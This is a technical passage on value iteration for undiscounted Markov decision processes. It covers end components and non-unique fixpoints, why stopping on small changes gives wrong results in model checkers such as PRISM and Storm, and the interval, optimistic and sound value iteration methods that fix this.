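Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) prove the theorem in *J-P* for countably many states and for rewards that may be infinite. They need this generality to verify programs that toss coins, because even a simple random walk can have an infinite expected running time. In infinite processes, there may be no single policy that achieves the return. Suppose that in state sᵢ the agent can either stop and collect i + 1 or move to sᵢ₊₁ without a reward. The return is infinite from every state, since the agent can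 collect an arbitrarily large reward by stopping late enough. But a policy that stops at some state collects a finite amount, and one that never stops collects nothing.

### End components

An end component consists of a non-empty set of non-final states and, for each of them, at least one action. These actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. In the example, A, B and the two free moves form an end component. The smallest end component is a one-state loop, which *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives as its example of a non-unique fixpoint.

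Baldan and colleagues show that the Bellman equation has a finite solution exactly when no step inside an end component has a positive reward. If some step does, the agent can repeat it and collect the reward infinitely often. If none does, then under any policy the agent collects rewards only until it reaches a final state or an end component, which takes a finite number of steps on average. Each policy's return is therefore finite, and since there are finitely many policies, the best return is finite too. If the step from B to A had a reward of 0.01, the values in the example would rise by 0.01 every two updates without limit.

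Multiple fixpoints also come from end components. Suppose first that there are no end components. Then every policy terminates with probability 1, because if a policy could run forever with positive probability, the states it visits infinitely often would include an end component. The Bellman operator is therefore a contraction in the weighted metric of the previous section and has a single fixpoint.

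Now suppose that all returns are finite and that there is an end component E. Choose a number c above the return of every state in E, and add to each of these states an imaginary exit that pays c. Let w be the optimal return of the extended process. It is finite, because the agent can use an imaginary exit only once, and it is at least c everywhere in E. It satisfies

w(s) = max(c, f(w)(s)) for s in E, and w(s) = f(w)(s) elsewhere,

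where f is still the operator of the original process. But from every s in E some action leads for nothing to states of E, whose values are all at least c. Hence f(w)(s) ≥ c, and the c in the maximum is superfluous. So w is a fixpoint of f, although the original process has no exit that pays c. Since c can be arbitrarily large, there are infinitely many such fixpoints. In the example, (5, 5) is the return of a process in which the agent could also leave with 5.

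A finite MDP with non-negative rewards and finite returns therefore has a unique fixpoint exactly when it has no end component. One remedy, which a later section describes, is to merge each maximal end component into a single state. Another is to change the iteration so that it moves away from fixpoints that are too high.

### Correct values and a wrong policy

At the correct values (2, 2), an agent in A can exit, which is worth 2, or move to B, which is worth v(B) = 2. Both actions attain the maximum, so an agent that always moves to B is greedy, meaning it always picks an action with the highest value. However, it loops forever and earns nothing.

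For the repairable machine, we concluded that the greedy policy was optimal because v* was a fixpoint of f_π and f_π had only one fixpoint. Here the circling policy has f_π(x, y) = (y, x), and every (c, c) is a fixpoint. The theorem, applied to a process without choices, shows that the return of π is the least of these, (0, 0). Discounting would remove the tie, since with γ = 0.9 the detour through B is worth only 0.81 · 2 = 1.62.

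We can say exactly what a greedy policy is missing. If π is greedy at v*, then applying f_π to v* any number of times leaves it unchanged. Written out for n steps, this means

v*(s) = expected reward of π in n steps + expected value of v* in the state reached after n steps

The last term is reward the agent has not yet collected. The policy is optimal if this term tends to 0, but for the circling agent it stays at 2.

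Policy iteration can fail in the same way. It evaluates the exit policy correctly as (2, 2), but the actions in A then tie, so it may switch to circling. Bertsekas notes in *Noncontractive Models*, a chapter of *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, that with non-negative rewards a round of policy iteration can make the policy strictly worse. Keeping the old action unless another is strictly better prevents this when all returns are finite.

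The same chapter gives a valid test for optimality. With non-negative rewards, a policy is optimal exactly when its return solves the Bellman equation. If the return of π is a fixpoint of f, it is at least v*, the least fixpoint. No policy can earn more than v*, so the return of π equals v*. The circling policy fails the test because its return is (0, 0) and f(0, 0) = (2, 0).

To construct an optimal policy from v*, we have to choose among the tied actions so that the agent makes progress. An action is tight if it attains the maximum at v*. Final states and other states with return 0 get rank 0. A state that has no rank yet gets rank k + 1 if one of its tight actions leads with positive probability to a state of rank k, and the policy takes that action. In the example, A gets rank 1 because of the exit, and B gets rank 2. Moving from A to B is tight but does not lower the rank.

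From any state, the policy has a positive chance of reaching rank 0 within as many steps as there are states, so it reaches rank 0 with probability 1. It then stays among states with return 0, because any state from which the agent could reach a state with positive return would have a positive return itself. The uncollected reward therefore tends to 0, so the policy is optimal.

Every state receives a rank. If some did not, their tight actions would lead only to unranked states. An optimal policy takes only tight actions, so from an unranked state it would stay among unranked states forever. Their returns are all positive, so the policy would always leave some reward uncollected, which contradicts its optimality.

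Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) use ranks of this kind in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. To prove a lower bound on the highest probability of reaching a target, they give each state a bound on its distance from the target along actions that increase the value. The distance must be finite wherever the claimed probability is positive, so a loop that never reaches the target cannot justify a positive value.

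### Costs instead of rewards

Suppose now that the exit from A costs 1 instead of paying 2. The operator becomes

f(v)(A) = max(−1, v(B)), f(v)(B) = v(A)

and its fixpoints are all (c, c) with c ≥ −1. The least one is (−1, −1), which is what an agent gets by leaving. But the agent can stay in the loop for nothing, so the return is 0. Value iteration from zero gives the right answer immediately. What fails is the end of the proof, which compares pre-fixpoints with the starting vector 0. The fixpoint (−1, −1) does not lie above 0, so the comparison never gets started.

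The theorem has a counterpart for non-positive rewards. *The optimal return is the greatest fixpoint among the vectors without positive entries, and in a finite MDP value iteration from zero decreases to it.* Most of the proof carries over with the inequalities reversed. The exchange of suprema fails because the return of a rule is now the infimum over n of its n-step rewards. The supremum of these infima over all rules can be smaller than the infimum over n of the suprema over all rules.

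To close this gap, we change the signs so that the agent minimises non-negative costs. Let g be the Bellman operator with the minimum in place of the maximum. It is monotone and continuous, so by Kleene's theorem its iterates from zero rise to its least fixpoint m. By the same induction as before, gⁿ(0) is the lowest expected cost over n steps. Every rule has a total cost of at least m, since its total cost is at least its cost over any n steps.

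We still need a policy that costs no more than m. Every state has finitely many actions, so one of them attains the minimum at m. Let π be the policy that takes these actions. Then g_π(m) = m, and since the cost of π is the least fixpoint of g_π, it is at most m. So m is the lowest expected cost, and the least fixpoint is the right solution for a minimising agent too. Batz and colleagues also prove the minimising case by extracting a policy from the least fixpoint, and it is the harder of the two cases in their work.

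This argument also shows that a minimising agent can safely be greedy. A maximising agent loses if it never collects a reward, but a minimising agent is not harmed by a cost it never incurs. The other test no longer works, though. When leaving costs 1, the policy that leaves has the return (−1, −1), which solves the Bellman equation, but the policy is not optimal. Bertsekas gives both tests in *Noncontractive Models* and shows that the greedy test is valid when rewards are nonpositive and the other when they are nonnegative.

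He also gives an example with infinitely many actions in which value iteration fails. The states are the numbers x ≥ 0. A step from x costs x and leads to 2x + u, where the agent may choose any u > 0, and the total cost is capped at 1. An agent that starts at 0 has to move to a positive number, and from then on its costs at least double with every step until the total reaches the cap. Its lowest cost is therefore 1. But for any fixed n, it can make the total cost of the first n steps arbitrarily small by choosing u small enough. The infimum of the n-step costs is therefore 0 for every n, so value iteration from zero leaves the value of state 0 at 0.

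The result for minimising agents also depends on what a run costs if it never ends. In the proof, a run costs the sum of its steps, so an endless free loop costs nothing. Many questions in verification concern the lowest cost of reaching a goal. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the standard convention there is that a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost. Under that convention, if an agent has to leave the loop at a cost of 1, its lowest cost is 1, but the least fixpoint of g is still 0. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) gives a similar example where the lowest expected reward is 0.6 but a free loop leads to a fixpoint with value 0. It adds that such loops are rare in case studies of this kind, because they would let infinitely many steps pass without any reward.

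### Rewards of both signs

If some rewards are positive and others negative, the return may not exist. Suppose an agent alternates between states A and B, receiving 1 in A and −1 in B. Starting from A, its total reward alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges. The equations v(A) = 1 + v(B) and v(B) = −1 + v(A) have the solution (c + 1, c) for every real c, so there is no least solution.

Even when the return exists, it need not be the least or the greatest fixpoint, and value iteration can miss it. Consider an agent that can wait for nothing in state A or take out a loan of 1, which brings it to state B. In B it has to repay 2, and the process ends. Taking the loan yields −1 overall, so it is best to wait for ever, and the return is 0 in A and −2 in B. The operator is

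f(v)(A) = max(v(A), 1 + v(B)), f(v)(B) = −2

The fixpoints are all pairs (c, −2) with c ≥ −1. Value iteration from zero reaches (1, −2) after one update and stays there. With n steps left, the agent's best choice is to wait until the last step and then borrow, because the process stops before the repayment. The best n-step reward is therefore 1 for every n, but no rule earns 1 when the process continues forever.

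*On Convergence of Value Iteration* (2014) studies when value iteration converges in a general total-cost model. It notes that convergence can be easier when the iteration starts above the optimal cost, or, in terms of rewards, below the optimal return. Starting below the return is not enough for the loan. From (−5, −5) the iteration gives (−4, −2) and then (−1, −2), where it stays, although the return is (0, −2).

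The signs of the rewards matter only where the agent can continue forever. If every policy terminates with probability 1, the fixpoint is unique whatever the signs, because the rewards cancel in the proof that the operator is a contraction.

### Does the iteration ever arrive?

In the loop, value iteration from zero reaches the return after two updates. For the boat in harbour, it approaches (4, 2) without ever reaching it. In *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, Varonka and Watanabe (2025) ask whether an algorithm can decide if fⁿ(x) = t for some n, given a Bellman operator f, a starting vector x and a target vector t, all with rational entries. They study operators for the maximum or minimum probability of reaching a target state, in processes without end components, so there is only one fixpoint v* and iteration converges to it from every starting vector.

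A Bellman operator is piecewise affine, meaning that it is a linear map plus a constant on each region where the same actions are best. For a single affine map, Kannan and Lipton found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether iterating the map from one given point ever reaches another. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved that no algorithm can decide this for piecewise affine maps in general, even with two variables.

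If t is not the fixpoint, the problem is decidable for any number of states. One can compute a number N of updates after which the iterates are closer to v* than t is. Since f is non-expansive and leaves v* unchanged, later iterates never move further from v*, so checking the first N iterates is enough.

If t = v* and the start lies below it, it is enough to record which states have their exact value. A state has its exact value after an update if and only if one of its tight actions leads only to states that had theirs before the update. There are finitely many such records, so the sequence eventually repeats, and following it until then shows whether all states ever become exact. In the boat example, the only tight action in harbour leads to the charter state, and a boat that survives the charter returns to harbour. So if both values start too low, neither can become exact.

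Starting above v* is harder, because an action that is not tight can look best when its successor is overestimated. In one of Varonka and Watanabe's examples, such an action determines the second update, yet the iteration reaches the fixpoint exactly in the third. They show that only tight actions can be best once the iterates are close enough to v*, and compute how long this takes. From then on a similar record suffices, except that a state now has its exact value only if all its tight actions lead to states with exact values.

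The remaining starting values are too high in some states and too low in others. From these, the iteration can reach v* by using different actions in different updates. Consider an example with three states where v* is ½ everywhere. State 1 has two actions. The first moves to each of the three states with probability ⅓, and the second stays in state 1 with probability ½ and moves to each of the other two with probability ¼. States 2 and 3 have one action each, which leads to state 1 with probability ⅓, back to the same state with probability ⅓, and to the target and to failure with probability ⅙ each. Starting from (0, ⅚, ⅚), the first update uses the first action in state 1 and gives (5/9, 4/9, 4/9). The second update uses the second action and gives (½, ½, ½). If the agent had to use the same action in every update, the values would never become exact.

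With two states, Varonka and Watanabe can also decide these cases. Once the iterates are near v*, a sequence that is still above v* in one state and below it in the other after two more updates will never reach v*. With three or more states, the problem remains open when some state has several tight actions.

For any number of states, it is decidable whether some fixed number of updates takes every starting vector with entries in [0, 1] to t. Because f is monotone, fⁿ(x) lies between the nth iterates from the all-zero and all-one vectors, so it is enough to test these two starting vectors.

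## A process that rarely moves: when it is safe to stop

Consider a process with one working state. At each step it stays where it is with probability 1 − p, and otherwise it reaches a goal or a failure with equal chance. If reaching the goal brings a reward of 1 and nothing else pays, the return is the probability of reaching the goal, which is ½ for every p > 0. The Bellman operator is

f(x) = (1 − p)x + p/2

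and value iteration from zero gives xₙ = ½(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) after n updates.

Let p = 10⁻⁶. The first update raises the value from 0 to 0.0000005. A program that stops once the value changes by less than 10⁻⁶ stops there, although the correct value is 0.5. A common alternative is to divide the change by the new value before comparing it with the same threshold. The program then runs for about 693,000 updates and stops near 0.25. Getting the error below 0.001 takes about 6.2 million updates.

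### Why a small change proves little

If a contraction has factor q and the last iteration changed the values by δ, the error is at most qδ/(1 − q), as in the machine-repair problem. This bound is the sum of the largest possible later changes, qδ, q²δ, q³δ and so on.

If a map is only non-expansive, later changes are no larger than δ, but they need not shrink at any particular rate. The bound on their total is δ + δ + δ + …, which is infinite, so we cannot bound the error from δ.

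The operator for our state is a contraction, but its factor q is 0.999999, so the error can be 999,999 times the last change. After the first update, the bound is 999,999 · 0.0000005 = 0.4999995, which equals the true error. A program that is given q can use this bound to stop safely. In a discounted problem, γ is such a factor and is part of the input. Without discounting, the factor (if there is one) depends on how slowly the process can terminate. No fixed threshold on the change is safe for all processes, because we can choose p small enough that the first change falls below it.

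For a single state, we can avoid the problem by ignoring the steps in which nothing happens and asking only where the process goes when it moves, which gives ½ at once. But a process can be slow even if it moves at every step and has no small transition probabilities. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives a simple example. A walker starts in the middle of a line, ten steps from a goal on one side and ten steps from a failure on the other. The first step goes to either side with probability ½. After that, each step leads one place further outwards with probability ½ and otherwise back to the middle. To finish, the walker must move outwards nine more times in a row, which has a probability of 1/512 on each attempt.

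By symmetry, the chance of reaching the goal is again ½. Value iteration assigns ½ to the place next to the goal in the first update, ¼ to the place behind it in the second, and so on. The middle stays at 0 until the tenth update, when it gets 1/1024, or about 0.000977. With a threshold of 0.001 on the absolute change, the iteration stops there. Haddad and Monmege ran the example in PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such processes. PRISM reported convergence with both stopping rules, giving 0.000977 after 10 updates with the absolute rule and 0.198 after 780 with the relative rule.

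One could instead calculate a safe number of updates in advance. Suppose the process has no end components. Put the final states in layer 0, and put a state in the next layer if each of its actions has a positive chance of leading to an earlier layer. If there are I layers above layer 0 and η is the smallest positive transition probability, then from any state the process ends within I steps with probability at least η^I, whatever the agent does. The chance that it is still running after nI steps is therefore at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. From this Haddad and Monmege conclude that

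I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉

updates are enough for an error of at most ε, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the walker, I = 10 and η = ½, so the formula gives 70,710 updates for ε = 0.001. The true number is far smaller, and the bound can grow exponentially with the number of states. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, consider bounds of this kind far too pessimistic for most models.

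### Wrong results from model checkers

PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, a program engineers use to calculate quantities such as the probability that a network protocol fails or the time it takes to finish. Discounting would distort these quantities, so model checkers use the undiscounted operator.

In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Baier, Klein and colleagues tested how often the stopping rule gives wrong results in practice. On a 41-state process from Haddad and Monmege, whose correct answer is 0.5, the model checker PRISM returned about 0.1943 and another, MRMC, returned 0. They also ran PRISM on 294 combinations of a model and a question from PRISM's benchmark suite, with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ on the absolute change. The error exceeded 10⁻⁶ in 67 of them, but exceeded 0.001 in only two and 0.01 in none.

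The largest error occurred in a model of a consensus protocol, for which the maximum expected number of steps is exactly 3267. PRISM returned 3266.9987 with the absolute rule and 3262.69 with the relative rule, the latter more than four steps too few. Outside the suite, Baier and colleagues found a much worse case in a simplified model of an error handler, where value iteration gave a probability of 0.3286 instead of about 0.6871.

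Most of the benchmark results were good enough, but nothing in the output distinguished them from the bad ones. Lowering the threshold helps only if the user knows how far to lower it. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a small MDP in which the maximum probability of reaching a given state is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both PRISM and Storm, the other main model checker, returned 0.7248. With 10⁻⁸, the result was 0.7497. Both errors were more than 20,000 times the threshold.

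Plain value iteration is still the default in PRISM. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the iteration stops when the relative change falls below 10⁻⁶, and the program reports an error if it hasn't stopped after 10,000 updates. PRISM would report this error for our rarely moving state, whose computed value would still be about 0.005 at that point. The limit does not help when the changes become small early on. Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2024), in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, say value iteration is also the default in Storm, because it copes better with large models.

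Both tools also offer safer methods, but the user has to choose them. The old rule still fails where it is in use, as *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, showed in 2026. They extended the walker's line to twenty steps on each side and added an action that jumps straight to the goal or the failure, with probability ½ each. To maximise the chance of reaching the goal, the walker should jump only when one step away from failure. The walker is twice as likely to get that far as to reach the goal by walking, and half of the jumps succeed, so there are two successes for every failure and the maximum is ⅔. By symmetry, the minimum is ⅓.

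Storm and a third model checker, mcsta, returned 0.500 and 0.247 with plain value iteration. In the maximising case, jumping is worth ½ from the first updates. The advantage of walking spreads back from the goal and halves with every place, so it is less than a millionth when it reaches the middle.

### Interval iteration

From a lower bound alone, one cannot tell how far away the solution is. Interval iteration adds an upper bound. For probabilities, it works as follows:

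1. Set x to 0 and y to 1 in every working state.
2. Replace x by f(x) and y by f(y).
3. If y(s) − x(s) is at most 2ε in every state, stop and output the midpoints. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The true vector v* always lies between x and y because f is monotone. The bounds x ≤ v* ≤ y hold at the start, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and every update preserves them because f(x) ≤ f(v*) = v* ≤ f(y). When the iteration stops, each midpoint is therefore within ε of the true value. This argument requires no contraction factor and no assumption about how fast the iteration converges.

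For the rarely moving state, the upper sequence is yₙ = ½(1 + (1 − p)ⁿ), so the gap yₙ − xₙ is (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the process has not moved in n steps. In general, xₙ is the best chance of reaching the goal within n steps, and yₙ is the best chance of avoiding failure for n steps.

| Updates | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000005 | 0.9999995 | 0.999999 |
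| 693,000 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.316 | 0.684 | 0.368 |
| 6,215,000 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.002 |

After the first update, where the absolute rule would stop the iteration, the interval still covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Its midpoint stays at 0.5 only because the goal and the failure are equally likely. If nine out of ten moves led to the goal, the midpoint would start at 0.5 and slowly approach 0.9.

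The second sequence makes the answer reliable, but it does not make the iteration faster. Reducing the error to 0.001 still takes 6.2 million updates, and each now involves two vectors. For the walker on the shorter line, Haddad and Monmege's program needed 10,548 updates to produce the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. In Quatmann and Katoen's example, PRISM and Storm both got the right answer with interval iteration after roughly 300,000 updates.

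Sometimes one can stop earlier by checking the gap only in the state of interest. In one of Haddad and Monmege's examples, a chain of length n, the initial state is accurate enough after n − 1 updates, while another state needs a number of updates proportional to n².

If all transition probabilities are fractions, interval iteration can give the exact solution. The true values are then also fractions, and their denominators have a known upper limit, so a narrow enough interval contains only one possible value. But Haddad and Monmege's limit is already 2.7 · 10²⁸ for three states and probabilities in tenths, so this is mainly of theoretical interest.

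They had first presented the method in 2014, in *Reachability in MDPs*. Brázdil and colleagues independently found the same stopping criterion for an algorithm that updates only the states it visits in simulated runs.

The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. If p is 10⁻¹⁷, 1 − p becomes 1 in double precision, so the upper bound for our state never moves. Ordinary rounding can also push a bound past the true value. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, prevent such crossings by rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. They verified both the algorithm and the code that runs it in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

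### When the upper bound gets stuck

The truth stays between the two sequences in every MDP, but the sequences need not meet. Take the loop from the previous section, and let the exit from A lead to a goal or a failure with probability ½ each. The operator is

f(v)(A) = max(½, v(B)), f(v)(B) = v(A)

The lower sequence goes from (0, 0) to (½, 0) and then to the correct values (½, ½). The upper sequence starts at (1, 1) and stays there, because (1, 1) is also a fixpoint, the greatest one with entries between 0 and 1. An agent that keeps circling never fails, so the best chance of avoiding failure for n steps is 1 for every n. The gap remains ½, so interval iteration runs forever.

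The same problem arises for a minimising agent. It can avoid the goal forever by circling, so the minimum probability of reaching it is 0. But when the update takes a minimum instead of a maximum, the upper sequence goes from (1, 1) to (½, 1) and then to (½, ½), where it stays.

End components are the only obstacle. Without them, the fixpoint is unique, as the previous section showed, and both sequences converge to it. The solution is therefore to remove the end components before iterating.

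### Merging end components

Two end components that share a state together form a larger one. The maximal end components, those that no larger one contains, therefore have no states in common. To find them, start with the set of all non-final states and their actions:

1. Delete every action that may lead out of the current set.
2. Split the set into groups of states that can all reach one another through the remaining actions.
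3. If there is only one group and it still has actions, it is a maximal end component. If there are several, treat each group as a new set and go back to step 1.

A state left on its own with no actions belongs to no end component. The repetition is necessary because an action may stay within the original set but lead from one group to another. The procedure takes polynomial time and depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

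An example from Haddad and Monmege has five non-final states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them, s and s′. One of these two also has an action g, which leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability ½ each. The dead end consists of two states, b and b′, between which the agent moves forever. The fifth state, t, has a single action, which leads to the goal with probability 0.2, to the loop between s and s′ with probability 0.5, and to the dead end with probability 0.3.

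Step 1 deletes g and the action of t, since both may lead to the goal. Step 2 then gives the groups {s, s′}, {b, b′} and {t}. The first two are the maximal end components.

The next step replaces each maximal end component with a single state. This state gets every action that may lead out of the component from any of its original states. Transitions into the component now lead to the merged state. Actions that are certain to stay inside would become self-loops with probability 1, so this step deletes them. It keeps actions that only sometimes lead back, like the single action of our rarely moving state. If no action leads out, as with b and b′, the merged state becomes a final state with value 0.

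Merging does not change the maximum probabilities. Inside an end component, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so an exit available in one state can be reached from all of them. Whatever the agent can achieve in the merged process, it can therefore also achieve in the original by going to the right exit first. Conversely, merging removes only the option of staying inside forever, which never reaches the goal and so cannot be better than leaving. The argument also holds for non-negative rewards when all returns are finite, because the steps inside an end component then earn no reward.

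The merged process has no end components. If it had one, replacing each merged state in it with the component it stands for would give an end component of the original process. That component would either lie outside all the maximal ones or properly contain one of them, and both are impossible. The only other possibility is a single merged state with an action that is certain to return to it, but we have deleted those actions. Every policy therefore terminates with probability 1, and the fixpoint is unique.

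In the example, s and s′ become one state with the single action g. The merged state's upper bound drops to ½ in the first update, and the value of t becomes 0.2 + 0.5 · ½ = 0.45. Without merging, even if we had set the dead end to 0, the upper sequence would have stopped at 1 for the loop and 0.7 for t.

The procedure is simpler when the agent minimises the probability of reaching the goal. Such an agent can avoid the goal by staying in any end component, so every state in one has value 0, and we can merge all these states with the failure state.

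*Optimistic Value Iteration* objects that merging end components needs extra memory, which is often already scarce for large models. Brázdil and colleagues avoid building the whole merged process in advance by detecting and merging end components during the iteration.

### An upper bound for rewards

Probabilities are never above 1, but expected rewards have no such natural upper bound. We first use a graph search to find and remove the states with infinite return, which are those from which the agent can reach an end component with a positive reward. Once the other end components have been merged, every policy terminates and all returns are finite, but we still need a guaranteed upper bound on them.

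Baier and colleagues bound the return by counting visits. The return of a policy is the sum, over all states t, of the expected number of visits to t times the reward there. If each visit to t has probability at least d(t) of being the last, the expected number of visits is at most 1/d(t). They then need a d(t) that holds for every policy.

The method computes d from the layers defined earlier. In layer 0, d is 1. For a state t in a higher layer, each action has a sum over its transitions to lower layers. Each term is the transition's probability multiplied by the d of the state it leads to, or by 1 if the process cannot get back to t from that state. The smallest of these sums over all actions is d(t). The sum is a lower bound on the chance that the process keeps moving down through the layers until it can no longer return to t.

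In the earlier example of the wearing machine, the old state is in layer 1 and the new state is in layer 2. Both have d = ½, which for the old state is the probability of scrapping. The process therefore visits each state at most twice on average. Each visit earns 1, so no return exceeds 4. The true returns were 4 and 3.

If we start the upper sequence at (4, 4), with the new machine first, one update gives (5, 3). The first entry has gone up, although it was already correct. This can happen because (4, 4) is above the solution but is not a pre-fixpoint. Baier and colleagues therefore keep the smaller of the old and new values in each state. Both are upper bounds, so the smaller one is too. Here this gives the exact solution, (4, 3), after one update.

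The modified sequence also converges to v* in general. It decreases and stays above v*, so it has a limit y ≥ v*. At the limit, taking the smaller value changes nothing, so y ≤ f(y). Applying f repeatedly gives y ≤ fⁿ(y) for every n, and fⁿ(y) converges to v* because the fixpoint is unique. Hence y = v*.

In larger models, the bounds can be far too high. Baier and colleagues also tried a cruder estimate of the return probabilities, based on the size of each group of mutually reachable states and the smallest transition probability within it. For about half of their benchmarks with rewards, the resulting bound was too large for double precision. The layered bound was lower, but often still several orders of magnitude above their best bound.

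The error of the upper sequence eventually shrinks geometrically, so a starting value 1,000 times too high adds a fixed number of updates instead of multiplying their number by 1,000. In one benchmark, the number of updates rose from 5 with plain value iteration to 159, but the increase was modest in most of the others.

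## Checking a guessed answer: bounds and certificates in model checkers

Suppose someone claims that the rarely moving state, with f(x) = (1 − p)x + p/2 and p = 10⁻⁶, has a return of at most 0.51. Interval iteration takes about 3.9 million updates to confirm this, but a single application of f is enough. It gives f(0.51) = 0.51 − 10⁻⁸, so 0.51 is a pre-fixpoint, and by the Knaster–Tarski theorem the least fixpoint lies below every pre-fixpoint:

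if f(u) ≤ u, then μf ≤ u.

This rule is called Park induction. It holds however many fixpoints f has and however u was found. A model checker can therefore guess an upper bound by any method and still return it with a proof.

The reversed rule, that u is a lower bound on the return whenever u ≤ f(u), is false. In the loop whose exit from A leads to the goal with probability ½, f(v)(A) = max(½, v(B)) and f(v)(B) = v(A). The vector u = (0.9, 0.9) satisfies u ≤ f(u), because f leaves it unchanged, but the return is (½, ½). The condition u ≤ f(u) proves that u is at or below the greatest fixpoint, so it guarantees a lower bound on the return only if f has no other fixpoint.

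### Optimistic value iteration

To use Park induction, a program needs a good guess. *Optimistic Value Iteration* obtains one from ordinary value iteration, on the grounds that its result is usually close to the truth and lacks only a proof. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Apply f repeatedly, starting from zero, until the values change by less than some threshold. Call the result v.
2. Guess an upper bound u by raising every entry of v slightly, either by adding ε or by multiplying by 1 + ε.
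3. Apply f to both v and u. If no entry of u has risen, u is a proven upper bound. Stop if it is close enough to v, and otherwise repeat this step.
4. If no entry of u has fallen, or if one has dropped below the matching entry of v, discard u, lower the threshold and return to step 1 with the current v. If some entries have risen and others have fallen, repeat step 3.

In an example from the same work, an agent in state s can make an attempt that reaches the goal with probability 0.1, fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it in s. It can also move to a loop of two states, whose exit reaches the goal with probability 0.4. Repeating the attempt is the best plan and succeeds with probability 0.5.

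With ε = 0.05, the first phase ends after four updates, with s at 0.42 and the loop states at 0.4. Plain value iteration would return 0.42 here. The guess is 0.47 for s and 0.45 for the loop states. Applying f raises 0.47 to 0.476 and leaves 0.45 unchanged, so the program discards the guess and lowers the threshold to 0.008. After the ninth update, s is at 0.474 and the new guess for it is 0.524. This time f lowers the guess to 0.519, which proves that the guess is an upper bound. The program returns 0.499, the midpoint between 0.479 and 0.519. Unlike interval iteration, it does not have to merge the loop states first.

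The algorithm may run forever, because a correct upper bound need not be a pre-fixpoint, as with (4, 4) for the wearing machine. Applying f repeatedly to (4, 4) gives (5, 3), (4, 3.5), (4.5, 3), (4, 3.25) and so on. The sequence converges to (4, 3), but one of the two values rises in every update, so Park induction never applies.

How we raise v also matters. If we add ε to both entries, the test fails. A new machine always becomes an old one, so its updated value is f(v)(n) + ε, which is greater than v(n) + ε because v(n) never stops rising. Multiplying by 1 + ε works better because the reward of 1 earned in the current step is not multiplied, so the updated value can fall below the raised one. With ε = 0.01, the test succeeds after 14 updates of v, when u is (4.008, 3.006) and f lowers it to (4.006, 3.004). Adding ε also works here if the program updates one state after the other and uses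 each new value at once, as the published implementation does.

End components can cause another failure, in which every guess rises towards a fixpoint that is too high. The implementation therefore also abandons a guess if checking it takes more than ten times as many updates as the previous phase. In the tests, the implementation terminated on every model.

These tests used 47 problems about probabilities and 47 about expected rewards from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models, with a relative error of 10⁻⁶. Optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration, and where it took much longer, plain value iteration had often returned a wrong result. It was faster than interval iteration on nearly all the reward problems because it needs no upper bound in advance. On the probability problems, no method was clearly faster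 until all methods received the same preprocessed models. Optimistic value iteration was then faster in all but six cases.

However, it helps little on our rarely moving state, because the guess v + 0.01 is correct only once v reaches 0.49, which takes 3.9 million updates.

### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen avoid this slow climb by tracking the probability that the process is still undecided. For a process without choices, let x(s) be the probability that it reaches the goal from s within k steps, and let y(s) be the probability that after k steps it has reached neither the goal nor a state from which the goal is unreachable. Value iteration can compute both.

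Let m be the largest return of any undecided state, and let s be a state that attains it. If the process is still undecided after k steps, it is in a state worth at most m. Hence m ≤ x(s) + y(s)·m, and therefore

m ≤ x(s) / (1 − y(s)),

provided that y(s) < 1. The same argument bounds the smallest return from below. So the returns of all undecided states lie between the smallest and the largest of these quotients, ℓ and u, and the return of a particular state s lies between x(s) + y(s)·ℓ and x(s) + y(s)·u.

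For the rarely moving state, one update gives x = p/2 and y = 1 − p. The quotient is exactly ½, so the method finishes after one update instead of 6.2 million. Quatmann and Katoen give an example with three undecided states. Starting from the first, the process is still undecided after three steps with probability 0.99996, but the quotients for all three states already equal the correct answer, 0.75.

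The quotient is the probability of success given that the process has been decided. The method is fast when this probability is about the same from every state, but for the walker on the line with ten steps to each side, it differs between states. The true value is ¾ one step from the goal and ¼ one step from failure, so u − ℓ cannot fall below ½. The gap in the middle is therefore at least half of y, whereas with interval iteration it is y. Halving the gap saves only about 1,100 of the 10,548 updates.

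With expected rewards, x(s) is the reward earned within k steps. A new wearing machine earns 2 in two steps and is still in use with probability ½, which gives the quotient 2/½ = 4. For an old machine the quotient is 1.5/½ = 3. Both returns therefore lie between 3 and 4, and the calculation needed no upper bound beforehand.

Choices complicate the method because the best action may depend on the value of the undecided states. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the first action leaves the process undecided with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails to reach the goal. The second reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and leaves the process undecided with probability 0.4. The first is better only if 0.8u ≥ 0.3 + 0.4u, or u ≥ 0.75. The algorithm starts without an upper bound, so it picks the first action. After two updates the largest quotient is 0.29, although the true maximum is 0.5. To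 avoid this error, the algorithm never lowers u below the value at which its chosen actions stop being best, here 0.75.

Sound value iteration is guaranteed to stop for any ε > 0 if every policy terminates. A policy can stay in an end component forever, so end components have to be merged first. On 130 benchmark problems, sound value iteration was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average, with the largest gains on problems that need many updates.

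### Guessing the value of a single state

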